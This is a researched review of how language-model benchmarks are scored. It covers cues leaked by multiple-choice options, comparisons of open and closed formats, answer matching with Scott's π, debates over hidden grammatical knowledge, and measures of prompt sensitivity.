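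Sometimes an option stands out because of its content. One question in the study by Balepur and colleagues asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model picked the bottle as the outlier and got the question wrong.

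### Answering without the question

To find out how much the options alone reveal about the answer, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They trained it on each benchmark's training set or, if there was none, on half of the test set, and measured its accuracy on items it had not been trained on. The last column below shows their results after the usual correction for chance.

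| Benchmark | Options | Chance level | Accuracy without the question | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% | 91% |

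Attempts to improve a benchmark sometimes made it easier to beat in this way. For MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra distractors for MMLU questions, and the corrected score rose from 19% to 34%. The trained model reached 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model had written all the questions and options. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce such problems, yet the trained model did better on it than on HellaSwag.

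These figures show how much a model could learn to extract from the options, but ordinary models extract less. The same Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro without the special training. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* also tested models without such training, and most gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, the reverse of the pattern in the table. A likely reason is that the trained model had learned the quirks of GPT-4 Turbo's distractors. Ordinary models still beat chance on MMLU-Pro, with corrected scores of about 5% to 10% for those not trained to reason. Across all the benchmarks, even the weakest reasoning model gained more from the options alone than the strongest non-reasoning model, and the best, Qwen3 32B, scored 13 points above chance.

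The history of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, shows how difficult it is to remove the cues. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025), the pen name of the researcher Alex Turner, reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's makers explained the weakness in a reply, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). They had designed the test for open answers and written many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another so that markers would recognise more replies. The multiple-choice version reused these answers. In an invented example, the options are "You will catch a cold", "You'll come down with a cold", "You get ill" and "Nothing in particular". Only one answer can be right, so a test-taker can rule out the three that mean nearly the same thing.

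Evans and colleagues replaced this version with one that has a single true and a single false answer, similar in length and format where possible. With two options there is no odd one out, but Qwen3-4B still learned to pick the true answer 83% of the time. One remaining cue is an opening negation such as "No", which an audit from the University of Utah, *judging by the cover*, found in 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers and 6% of its false ones. If the two answers in a pair vary independently, a test-taker who picks the answer that opens with a negation when only one does, and otherwise guesses at random, would score about 60%. True answers also tend to be longer and more hedged, which may explain part of the gap between 60% and 83%.

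### Whether models use the cues

A model that could find the right option from a cue may know the answer anyway, as Chandak and colleagues accept. Subtracting a model's score without the question from its score with the question therefore doesn't give its real ability.

Evans and colleagues thought that models of the time made little use of the odd-one-out cue, because nearly all the models they tested scored higher on the new two-option version, which lacks the cue, than on the old one. But guessing at random also produces higher scores with two options. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest would score 68% with five options and 80% with two. Even if the cue had added ten points to its old score, the model would still have scored higher on the new version. Their comparison therefore cannot rule out a moderate effect.

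Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models with and without the questions on samples from three benchmarks. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, the school science test, from the options alone. On ARC and MMLU, scores were much higher with the questions, so cues in the options cannot explain most of those scores. The results on the graduate-level SuperGPQA were more worrying, because GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did about as well without the question as with it when they had to answer without reasoning. When they could reason, their scores with and without the question clearly differed.

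The researchers also studied how models succeed without the question. They sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning about ARC options by strategy. Some used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, noticed what some options had in common or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if it picked the right option and 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one. Shallow cues were more common in the reasoning behind wrong answers. Written reasoning is not always the true cause of an answer, so the researchers ran checks. In one, GPT-5 predicted a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. They still treat the reasoning as tentative evidence, and they could not rule out that the models had seen some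 of the questions in training.

Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly without seeing the question is not always a flaw, because it can require the skills the test is meant to measure. This is a better defence of the models than of the tests. Reconstructing a missing question takes skill, but a normal test includes the question, so this skill does not raise the score. Knowing what spiders eat is real knowledge and does help in a normal test, but it is not enough to answer the question in free text, which is the ability Chandak and colleagues want to measure.

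### Reasoning before and after seeing the options

A more direct test of inflation is to give a model the same questions in open and closed form. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* does this on 15 benchmarks, with models that range from small open ones to OpenAI's o3. The researchers varied what the models saw while they reasoned:

- the question only, with an answer in free text
- the question and the options
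- the options only
- the question first, then the options, with only a letter as the final reply

To separate the help that options give from luck, they subtracted the score that free-text accuracy f plus random picking among n options would produce. They call the rest of the closed score C exploitation:

E = C − [f + (1 − f)/n]

A model with 60% in free text should get 70% with four options. If it gets 90%, then E is 20 points.

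Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the answer options while reasoning than when they answered in free text, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. The strongest model in the study, o3, was an exception because it scored 77.34% in free text, so its gap could not have exceeded 23 points. Nearly every model also scored higher than its free-text accuracy plus random guessing would predict.

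When models had to finish their reasoning before they saw the options, their closed scores were a good guide to their free-text performance. All but one of the models in this comparison did better when they saw the options from the start, even after the researchers subtracted what each model could score from the options alone. The scoring favored the delayed version, because it gave credit there if either the free-text answer or the letter was right. The researchers chose this rule because models sometimes worked out the right answer and then picked the wrong letter.

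This procedure works less well for reasoning models, which reason again once the options appear. The researchers avoided this with Qwen3 models by switching off reasoning for the final choice. The Qwen3 models gained more from seeing the options early than any non-reasoning model did.

Answer options can raise scores by correcting small slips, because a model can pick the option nearest to its own wrong answer. Raman and colleagues looked at questions that reasoning models got wrong in free text and right with options. Picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of these cases. Among the other models, the share ranged from 18% for Qwen2.5 14B to 86% for Gemma 3 12B, so for some models this accounts for most of the gain.

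The other 77% may not all be exploitation. A model that tries a question twice may succeed the second time by luck. Free-text grading was also strict, because the researchers used a program instead of a second model. The program rounded the reference answer to as many significant figures as the model gave. If the reference was 2.9, a reply of 2.89 counted as wrong, even if 2.89 was the more exact value. Such strict grading makes the gap look larger than it is.

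### Leaving out the right answer

A model that works out an answer and then looks for it in the list should notice when that answer is missing. Raman and colleagues tested this by replacing one option in each question with "No other option is correct". For questions with n options, they replaced the right answer in one of every n questions, which made the new option correct, and replaced a wrong option in the rest.

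They first tried this without showing the questions. Reasoning models' lead over the others fell from 12.6 points in the options-only test to 5.3 points. The reasoning models picked the new option 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning suggests that they often thought the task was a trick question.

When models could see the question but received the options only after a first round of reasoning, most lost between 2 and 15 points. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 picked the new option in 58% of cases where that option was correct and 6% of cases where it was wrong. Raman and colleagues infer that the model mostly chose the option when its own answer was not listed, and was not drawn to the wording itself.

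In the remaining 42% of cases where the right answer was missing, the model chose a wrong option. It may have relied on the list more than on its own reasoning, or it may have made an ordinary mistake. For several of the mathematics and programming benchmarks, the wrong options were incorrect answers that other language models had given, so a model that made a common mistake would often find its answer on the list.

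Another reason wrong choices are hard to interpret is that the option a model picks often gives a misleading picture of its mistake, according to the summary of *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

### How well each method predicts free-text success

If options inflate scores, testers need another way to mark large numbers of answers. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, and they measured how often it and other methods agreed with correct grading of the free reply.

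Plain percentage agreement would be misleading here. If a model is right 70% of the time, a useless grader that approves everything agrees with the truth on 70% of replies. The researchers therefore used Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Pₑ equals m² + (1 − m)², where m is the average share of replies that the two methods mark correct. π is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals the level expected by chance. For the useless grader, m is 0.85 and Pₑ is 0.745, so π is about −0.18.

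They began with the hardest problems in MATH, where a program can check whether two mathematical expressions are equal. The tested model was Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| String scoring, options not in the prompt | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 judges the reply without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matches the reply to the reference | 0.97 |
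| DeepSeek V3 matches the reply to the reference | 0.98 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did far better than a 671-billion-parameter judge that had no reference answer. Judging an answer without a reference can be almost as hard as solving the problem.

The result for judging each option separately shows why average scores are not enough. In this format, the model gets credit only if it accepts the right option and rejects all the others. Accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But a π of 0.43 at these averages means this format and correct grading agreed on only about 72% of the questions.

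Part of the contrast between multiple choice and answer matching comes from how they were compared. A matcher grades the same reply as the checking program, but multiple choice requires the model to answer again. Two free-text attempts at a problem would sometimes disagree as well, so multiple choice could not have reached an agreement score of 1 even if the options had given no help. But random variation would not explain why, in 85% of the disagreements, the model was right with options and wrong without them.

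Two of the researchers hand-graded replies from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B to questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which have answers in ordinary language. The results were similar. Recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. When the strongest judges made errors, they approved a wrong reply over 80% of the time. Without options, scores on the GPQA-Diamond questions that suited free text fell by over 20%, and the best model reached 60%.

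Answer matching became this accurate only recently. Grades from Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, agreed with human grades about as poorly as multiple-choice results did. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool a matcher, for example by giving a vague reply or several answers at once.

### Questions that lose information without their options

Hiding the options can make a question ambiguous as well as harder. "What was a cause of the war?" may have one right answer among four options but a dozen without them. If a model gives one of the other eleven, a marker with a single reference answer will mark that answer wrong. This widens the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores even if the model was not exploiting the options.

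Chandak and colleagues took the most care over this. They first used DeepSeek V3 to remove more than half of MMLU-Pro as unsuitable for free text. Human graders then examined 800 of the remaining questions and kept 493. They also kept 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. Law, psychology and history lost many questions, so the measured gap applies mostly to science and mathematics. The study's matching rule was also strict, since a reply less specific than the reference answer did not count as correct.

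Raman and colleagues used simpler rules. They removed questions that contained phrases such as "which of the following" or did not end in a full stop or a question mark, which left 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. They then dropped questions whose answers their program could not grade. These rules remove questions that refer to the options but not those that are merely vague. The human graders in the other study rejected 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions that had already passed a filter, so some of the 30 to 40 points in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* probably comes from ambiguous questions.

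Another way to estimate how much harder the open questions are is to test people on both versions. In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built FreeMedQA, a set of medical questions in matching open and closed forms. Without options, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored 39.43 points lower on average, while people scored 22.29 points lower. People's drop was more than half as large as the models', but this does not show that ambiguity caused it, because people also use options to eliminate wrong answers and recognise answers they could not have recalled. The models' additional drop of about 17 points suggests that they depended on the options more than people did.

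Singh and colleagues also hid more and more of each question. With the whole question hidden, the models scored 6.7 points above chance on average when they had answer options, and GPT-4o reached 37.34%. Free-text scores were near zero, as expected, because the models had no question to answer, so these scores don't measure medical knowledge. Together, the two results confirm that the options alone contain usable information.

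The gap also persists in newer models. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, no chatbot did worse with options than without them in any of the regional news sets, even though the researchers compared the score with options to the highest of three free-text grades. The gap varied greatly by language, reaching 32 points for GPT-5 on Arabic news. If a chatbot writes less well in Arabic, its free-text score could fall this far behind even when it has the right facts.

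## The view that free text hides what a model knows

Answer options can lead a model to an answer it could not have produced, but free-text questions can cause the opposite error, because a model may know something and fail to show it in its reply. Psychologists face the same problem with infants who understand words they cannot yet say. An older child may fail a test by misunderstanding the question or losing track of a fact in it, and a psychologist who treated every such failure as a lack of ability would underestimate the child.

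Hu and Frank apply the same reasoning to language models, and they distinguish lowering a test's task demands from making it easier. In a multiplication test, replacing 17 × 24 with 7 × 4 makes the test easier because the multiplication is simpler. Replacing a story about egg boxes with just 7 × 4 removes the reading but leaves the multiplication unchanged. Hu and Frank would call this second change a move to a purer test. A purer test can even be harder, since a familiar story helps some test-takers.

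### Coming first and beating the alternatives

Their argument for models starts from the fact that both formats can use the same probabilities. Under greedy decoding, a model writes an answer only if that answer beats everything else it could write. Under string scoring, the answer only has to beat the alternatives on the list:

written: P(correct) > P(x) for every other x

chosen: P(correct) > P(x) for every other x on the list

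This is how a model can pass the closed version of the puzzle about the chair and the coat and fail the open one.

If each answer is a single token and the tester applies no corrections, a correct answer that is the most probable of all tokens is also the most probable of the listed options. Accuracy with listed options therefore can't be lower than open accuracy, and the open-closed gap is always zero or positive. A model with random probabilities would show a gap too, so the gap alone is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

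The argument also depends on keeping the options out of the prompt. Listing them changes the model's input and therefore its probabilities, and lets the model use every way of exploiting the options. Much of the disagreement between this view and the inflation view is therefore about two different closed tasks, one with the options in the prompt and one without.

### Asking a model about language

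A second kind of demand comes from asking a model about its knowledge when the tester could measure that knowledge directly. To find out whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, a tester can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Or the tester can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that understood the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

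Hu and Levy, in *Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models’ linguistic generalizations*, checked this in 2023 with three Flan-T5 models and three models from the GPT-3 family. They used four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence
- picking the more plausible of two last words ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview")
- judging whether a single sentence is good English
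- picking the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied"

They measured the probabilities directly and also asked the question in three ways. The table shows how closely the size of a model's preference under each prompt correlated with its directly measured preference, where 1 is perfect agreement. (For the first task, they correlated the probabilities of the right word.)

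| Task | Simple question | Instruction | Question placed after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Compare two last words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Judge one sentence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Compare two sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The further a task was from plain word prediction, the more weakly the two methods' results correlated. Accuracy is a better basis for comparing the methods, because a weak correlation doesn't show which one is better and can occur even when both choose the same answers, if they do so by very different margins. Direct measurement was nearly always the most accurate. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best when the prompt was phrased as an instruction.

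In one comparison, the direct method had an advantage because it compared two sentences, while the prompts showed only one and asked for a yes-or-no judgement. When the prompts showed both sentences, every model that had been above chance became more accurate, though direct measurement generally remained more accurate. Hu and Levy tested only English and gave no worked examples, which might have helped the models understand the question. They conclude that a model's failure on such a prompt does not prove that it lacks the knowledge.

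None of these models wrote a free answer. Choosing between "yes" and "no" and comparing two probabilities are both closed tasks, so the study isolates the demand of being questioned, without the added demand of writing an answer.

### The demand gap

Hu and Frank tested both kinds of demand on 13 base models from five families (Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral), with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They expected these demands to hinder weaker models most, as they do younger children, so the difference between scores on low-demand and high-demand tests would shrink as models improved. They call this difference the demand gap.

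Two of their four tests compared writing with choosing. The first used digit matrices, in which the model has to complete a pattern like this one:

[5 9 3] [8 9 2] [1 9 7]

[8 4 7] [1 4 3] [5 4 2]

[1 2 2] [5 2 7] [

The middle digit is constant within each row, and the outer digits are the same sets in a new order, so the answer is 8 2 3. In the open version, the model kept writing until it closed the bracket. In the closed version, the researchers compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers. The second test used reflection problems such as the one about the coat. For these, the researchers compared the right answer with the tempting one in the closed version and marked the replies in the open version by hand.

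The other two tests compared the probabilities a model gives to plain text with its responses to a question about that text. For word prediction, Hu and Frank used passages whose last word a reader can guess only from the whole text. They measured that word's probability after the passage alone, and again after a prompt that asked for the most likely next word. For grammar, they used minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature ("Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs"). They compared the probabilities of the two sentences. They also asked the model which sentence was more correct, with the sentences in both orders, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2".

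The low-demand method generally gave better results, and the gap between the methods tended to be smaller in larger models. The researchers also tested OLMo 7B on two of the tasks at ten points during its training. The table gives their statistics on whether the gap changed with model size or training. A small p means that a pattern this strong would be unlikely if the gap did not change.

| Test | Change with model size | Change with training time |
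|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | z = 2.63, p = 0.009 | z = 2.64, p = 0.008 |
| Reflection problems | not significant | not tested |
| Word prediction | t = 7.65, p = 0.005 | t = 24.41, p < 0.0001 |
| Grammar | z = 2.00, p = 0.046 | not tested |

During training, OLMo's closed score on the digit matrices started to climb sooner than its open score. On word prediction, its directly measured score soon levelled off at a high value, while its prompted score kept improving. Pythia was the main exception, because its gap between writing and choosing stayed about the same at every size. Hu and Frank tentatively attribute this to its much smaller training set of 207 billion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other families with known figures.

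The digit-matrix result is weaker evidence than it looks, because lucky guesses can produce the same pattern. Hu and Frank measured the gap between writing and choosing answers in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)) for an accuracy of p, and did not correct for chance. Suppose a model knows 10% of the answers. It gets only those right when writing, and when choosing it guesses the rest at random from four options. It scores 10% when writing and 32.5% when choosing, a gap of 1.47 in log odds. A better model that knows 60% scores 60% and 70%, a gap of 0.44. The better model's gap is more than two thirds smaller, although writing hid no knowledge in either model.

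The reflection problems, which are meant to test whether someone can override an intuition, have a different weakness. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. The small ones slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but much preferred some unusual third answer to either. In the closed version, a small model therefore gets credit for resisting an intuition it never had, and it is hard to see this as a hidden ability to reflect.

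Neither objection applies to the tests of word prediction and grammar. Word prediction has no options to pick from, and chance is 50% for both ways of testing grammar. These results do support a demand gap, but one caused by being asked a question. They also come from base models that were current in early 2024 and had not been trained to answer questions, whereas chat models have had a great deal of such training. If the demand gap shrinks with ability, it should be small in today's best models, so it is unlikely to explain most of the 27 points that GPT-5.5 lost on atmospheric science problems when Ran and colleagues hid the options.

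### The dispute over grammaticality judgements

Two groups of researchers argued publicly about the same issue, both working partly with the same 80 sentences. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) wrote or collected ten sentences for each of eight grammatical phenomena, half of them ungrammatical. They asked two GPT-3 models (davinci2 and davinci3) and ChatGPT whether each sentence was grammatically correct, ten times per sentence.

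The models were right 57.2% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. They answered yes in 74.7% of cases. Davinci3 answered yes in 89.1%, so it was almost perfect on grammatical sentences and wrong on most of the others. On average, nearly two of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its usual answer. Some of this variation may come from sampling, because Dentella and colleagues left the models on default settings, which normally add some randomness to the choice of tokens. Sampling does not explain the low accuracy, though. When the researchers counted only each model's usual answer to a sentence, the share of yes answers rose to 85.0%. Eighty native speakers did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and far better on the ungrammatical ones. The researchers concluded that the models were not sensitive to the grammatical violations.

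Hu, Mahowald and colleagues disputed this in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024). They paired every sentence with one in nearly the same words that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked whether the models assigned the grammatical version a higher probability. Davinci2 and davinci3 now scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except center embedding (clauses nested inside one another), on which people were right only 47.1% of the time. The probabilities also predicted human judgments of individual sentences. The less surprising a sentence was to the model compared with its counterpart, the more often people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

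Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key, because 43% of the human participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key counted as ungrammatical. The test format had also differed slightly, since people pressed one of two keys while the models could reply freely. When the researchers gave the models the human instructions, to answer C for correct or N for not correct, the bias towards yes disappeared in every model except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, outscored the human participants.

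The first group answered briefly in *Reply to Hu et al* (2024) and at greater length elsewhere. In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) objected that success on one task doesn't support a general claim about human-like ability, just as a clock that shows the right time may still be broken. They also saw a double standard, because people had judged single sentences while the models only had to rank two. They argued that if probability reflected grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off was right only 60% of the time for davinci2, 58% for davinci3, and 55% to 61% for the 13 models that Hu and Frank had tested.

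Leivada and colleagues also criticized how the rerun was marked. The other group had counted one model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as a C. Leivada and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo might have been trained on online copies of the sentences, though they offered no direct evidence.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answered the argument about the cut-off. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, as well as on its grammar. If m is the message, ε the small probability of a grammatical slip and A roughly a constant, then for the two sentences of a minimal pair

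log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Suppose that a grammatical sentence with a common message has a log probability of −20, one with a rare message has −35, and a grammatical error lowers either value by 8. The ungrammatical versions then get −28 and −43. Each grammatical sentence is more probable than its ungrammatical version, but no single cut-off separates the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones, because the ungrammatical sentence with the common message (−28) is more probable than the grammatical one with the rare message (−35). Similarly, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

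The researchers then used GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B to measure how often a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one. This happened at most 75% of the time, even after correcting for length or word frequency. On minimal pairs, the models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time. Scores for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should therefore be expected to overlap even when a model has learned the grammar. But 80% is well short of perfect, and the near-perfect results on the original 80 sentences may not hold for other sentences.

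Each side's evidence supports a narrower claim than the one it made. Dentella and colleagues showed that three models from 2022 and early 2023 could not reliably tell a user whether a sentence was grammatical, and the rerun with human instructions confirmed this for the two models it retested. They did not show that the models were insensitive to the violations, and the minimal pairs are good evidence that the models were sensitive to them for most of the phenomena. Hu and colleagues did not show that davinci2 and davinci3 could judge a sentence as people do. Leivada and colleagues were right to distinguish that ability from sensitivity to violations, but their cut-off test cannot show that the models had learned no grammar. Matching the words within a pair does not rule out the possibility that the models had simply encountered similar word sequences more often in grammatical form.

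The critics later used a task that requires no knowledge of grammatical terms. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) asked seven models and 400 people questions such as whether Mary deceived Lucy, given that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". As a group, the models did no better than chance, though GPT-4 was right 83% of the time. The models' odds of answering correctly were about 2.8 times as high when they had to reply in one word as when they could write freely, while people did equally well both ways. Part of that difference may come from the marking, which was more lenient for one-word replies.

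In December 2025, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues reported similar failures in OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. The model correctly handled "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", but when they replaced "dog" with the invented word "glart" and added one "glarts" too many, it accepted the result. A model that can reason at length about syntax presumably interprets "grammatical" correctly, so misreading the term is a weaker explanation for these failures. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from a series of single prompts, each repeated three times.

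### When any failure can pass for hidden success

If researchers may keep changing the format until a model passes, no failure will count against the model. Trying more formats also tends to raise the best score by chance. A model that guesses at random on 20 two-option questions gets 10 right on average, but if a researcher tries ten formats, with the model guessing independently in each, and reports the best score, the expected result is between 13 and 14.

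Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, defend the search for hidden ability but put limits on it. They count a feature of a test as an auxiliary demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. This excludes features that lead to lucky successes, such as right answers that happen to be common words. By their standard, asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is an auxiliary demand, because a speaker can follow a rule without being able to talk about it. For example, a model that had never encountered the word "grammatical" in training could not answer the question, even if its own grammar was good.

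The same standard supports this view less well when the extra demand is writing an answer. Solving a digit matrix means producing the missing digits, and a model that only ranks them above a few alternatives has not done that. The supposed extra demand is therefore a large part of the ability itself. By contrast, a model that worked out the digits but lost the mark for putting them in the wrong brackets would have the ability. The case for hidden knowledge is thus strongest when a model fails because of the question's wording or the form of the reply, and weakest when it fails because it has trouble finding the answer.

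Some cases remain open even with an agreed standard. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter analogies, on which models do worse when the tester shuffles the alphabet. One group infers that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. The other replies that a shuffled alphabet requires the model to count positions, which models of the time did badly. A tester could settle much of this dispute by giving the model a counting tool and checking whether the errors go away.

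A fair comparison also gives people and models the same help. In an earlier study of deeply nested sentences, people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as the people or better. This is more convincing than most evidence that a test underestimated models, because the human test already included extra help and Lampinen didn't find the change by trying formats until one worked.

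A claim of hidden ability is also more convincing if it predicts something beyond the score it was meant to explain. The sentence probabilities, for example, predicted which sentences people would accept. Evidence from inside a model can be stronger still. Millière and Rathkopf cite a small network that had learned a general method of addition, although answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with its results. Researchers found the method by examining the network's internals, so their evidence did not depend on finding a test format the network could pass.

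## The view that scoring and vague prompts create most of the sensitivity

Scores also change when a tester rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. This prompt sensitivity affects both open and closed tasks. Several research groups now attribute much of it to how models are tested. They argue that testers use scoring rules that score good replies incorrectly, and that many test prompts didn't state the task. Researchers had long treated the sensitivity as a weakness of the models, because a model that answers correctly after "Answers:" and wrongly after "ANSWERS:" hardly seems to have the knowledge being tested.

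### Large swings from small changes

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five worked examples and a new item, all in a format such as "Passage: … Answer: …". They wrote rules that produced equivalent formats by varying capitalization, punctuation, spacing and option numbering. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and compared the best accuracy with the worst. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B.

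In one task, the model had to sort short passages by type of stereotype (gender, profession, race or religion). Its accuracy was 4.3% when colons followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the colons must have biased the model towards wrong labels.

Changing the format could also change which of two models scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different format. No format worked well for every model. If one format beat another for Llama 2 7B, the same was true for Llama 2 13B only 57% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

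Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, instead had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions of two benchmarks, LMENTRY (simple word exercises) and BIG-bench Hard, and checked the paraphrases by hand. This left about 240 versions per task for LMENTRY and 175 for BIG-bench Hard. The study also used a third benchmark, and covered 39 tasks, 20 models and about 6.5 million test items in total. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for first place at 74% when each had its best prompt, but averaged 17% and 15% over all the prompts.

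Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in instructions to write a word without a certain letter also changed scores. Flan-T5-large lost 28 points on average, and the larger Flan-T5-XL gained 46. The accuracies that Mizrahi and colleagues list for this task are all multiples of 1/26, so the test seems to have only 26 questions, one per letter of the alphabet. A score near 50% would then have a standard error of about ten points. That error is too small to explain why another model, Nous-Hermes, went from 4% to 65% when a colon replaced the full stop at the end of the instruction.

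Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of the permitted answers. For the BIG-bench tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues accepted only replies that matched the reference text exactly, a rule they considered somewhat strict but fair. Others later criticized both methods.

### Measures of prompt sensitivity

Sclar and colleagues measure sensitivity by the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. The spread is easy to understand, but it grows as the tester tries more prompts. They estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would add at least five points to the spread on about 17% of tasks. The standard deviation of the scores does not grow this way. For ten prompts whose scores follow a bell curve, the spread averages about three standard deviations, so a spread of 7.5 points and a standard deviation of 2.5 points describe roughly the same sensitivity.

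Neither figure tells the reader whether the models change places. For that, testers can rank K models under two prompts and calculate Spearman's rank correlation, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. With four models, swapping two neighbours in one of two identical rankings lowers it to 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

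Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's W, which compares the rankings from all the prompts at once. For m prompts and n models, they added up each model's ranks to get a total R, and calculated

W = 12 Σ(R − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

where R̄ is the average total. If every prompt gives the same ranking, the totals lie far apart and W is 1. If the rankings have nothing in common, the totals are nearly equal and W is close to 0. On LMENTRY, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, depending on the task.

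All these measures require a score for each prompt, so any fault in the scoring affects them. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, avoided scores altogether. They collected a model's reply y to each of N equivalent prompts x and measured how much the probability of each reply changed under the other prompts:

ψ = [1 / (N(N − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) |log (P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ))|

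Lⱼ is the number of tokens in reply yⱼ. Suppose a model replies "C" to two prompts, with a probability of 0.8 under one and 0.4 under the other. Its accuracy is the same both times, but ψ is log 2, or 0.69.

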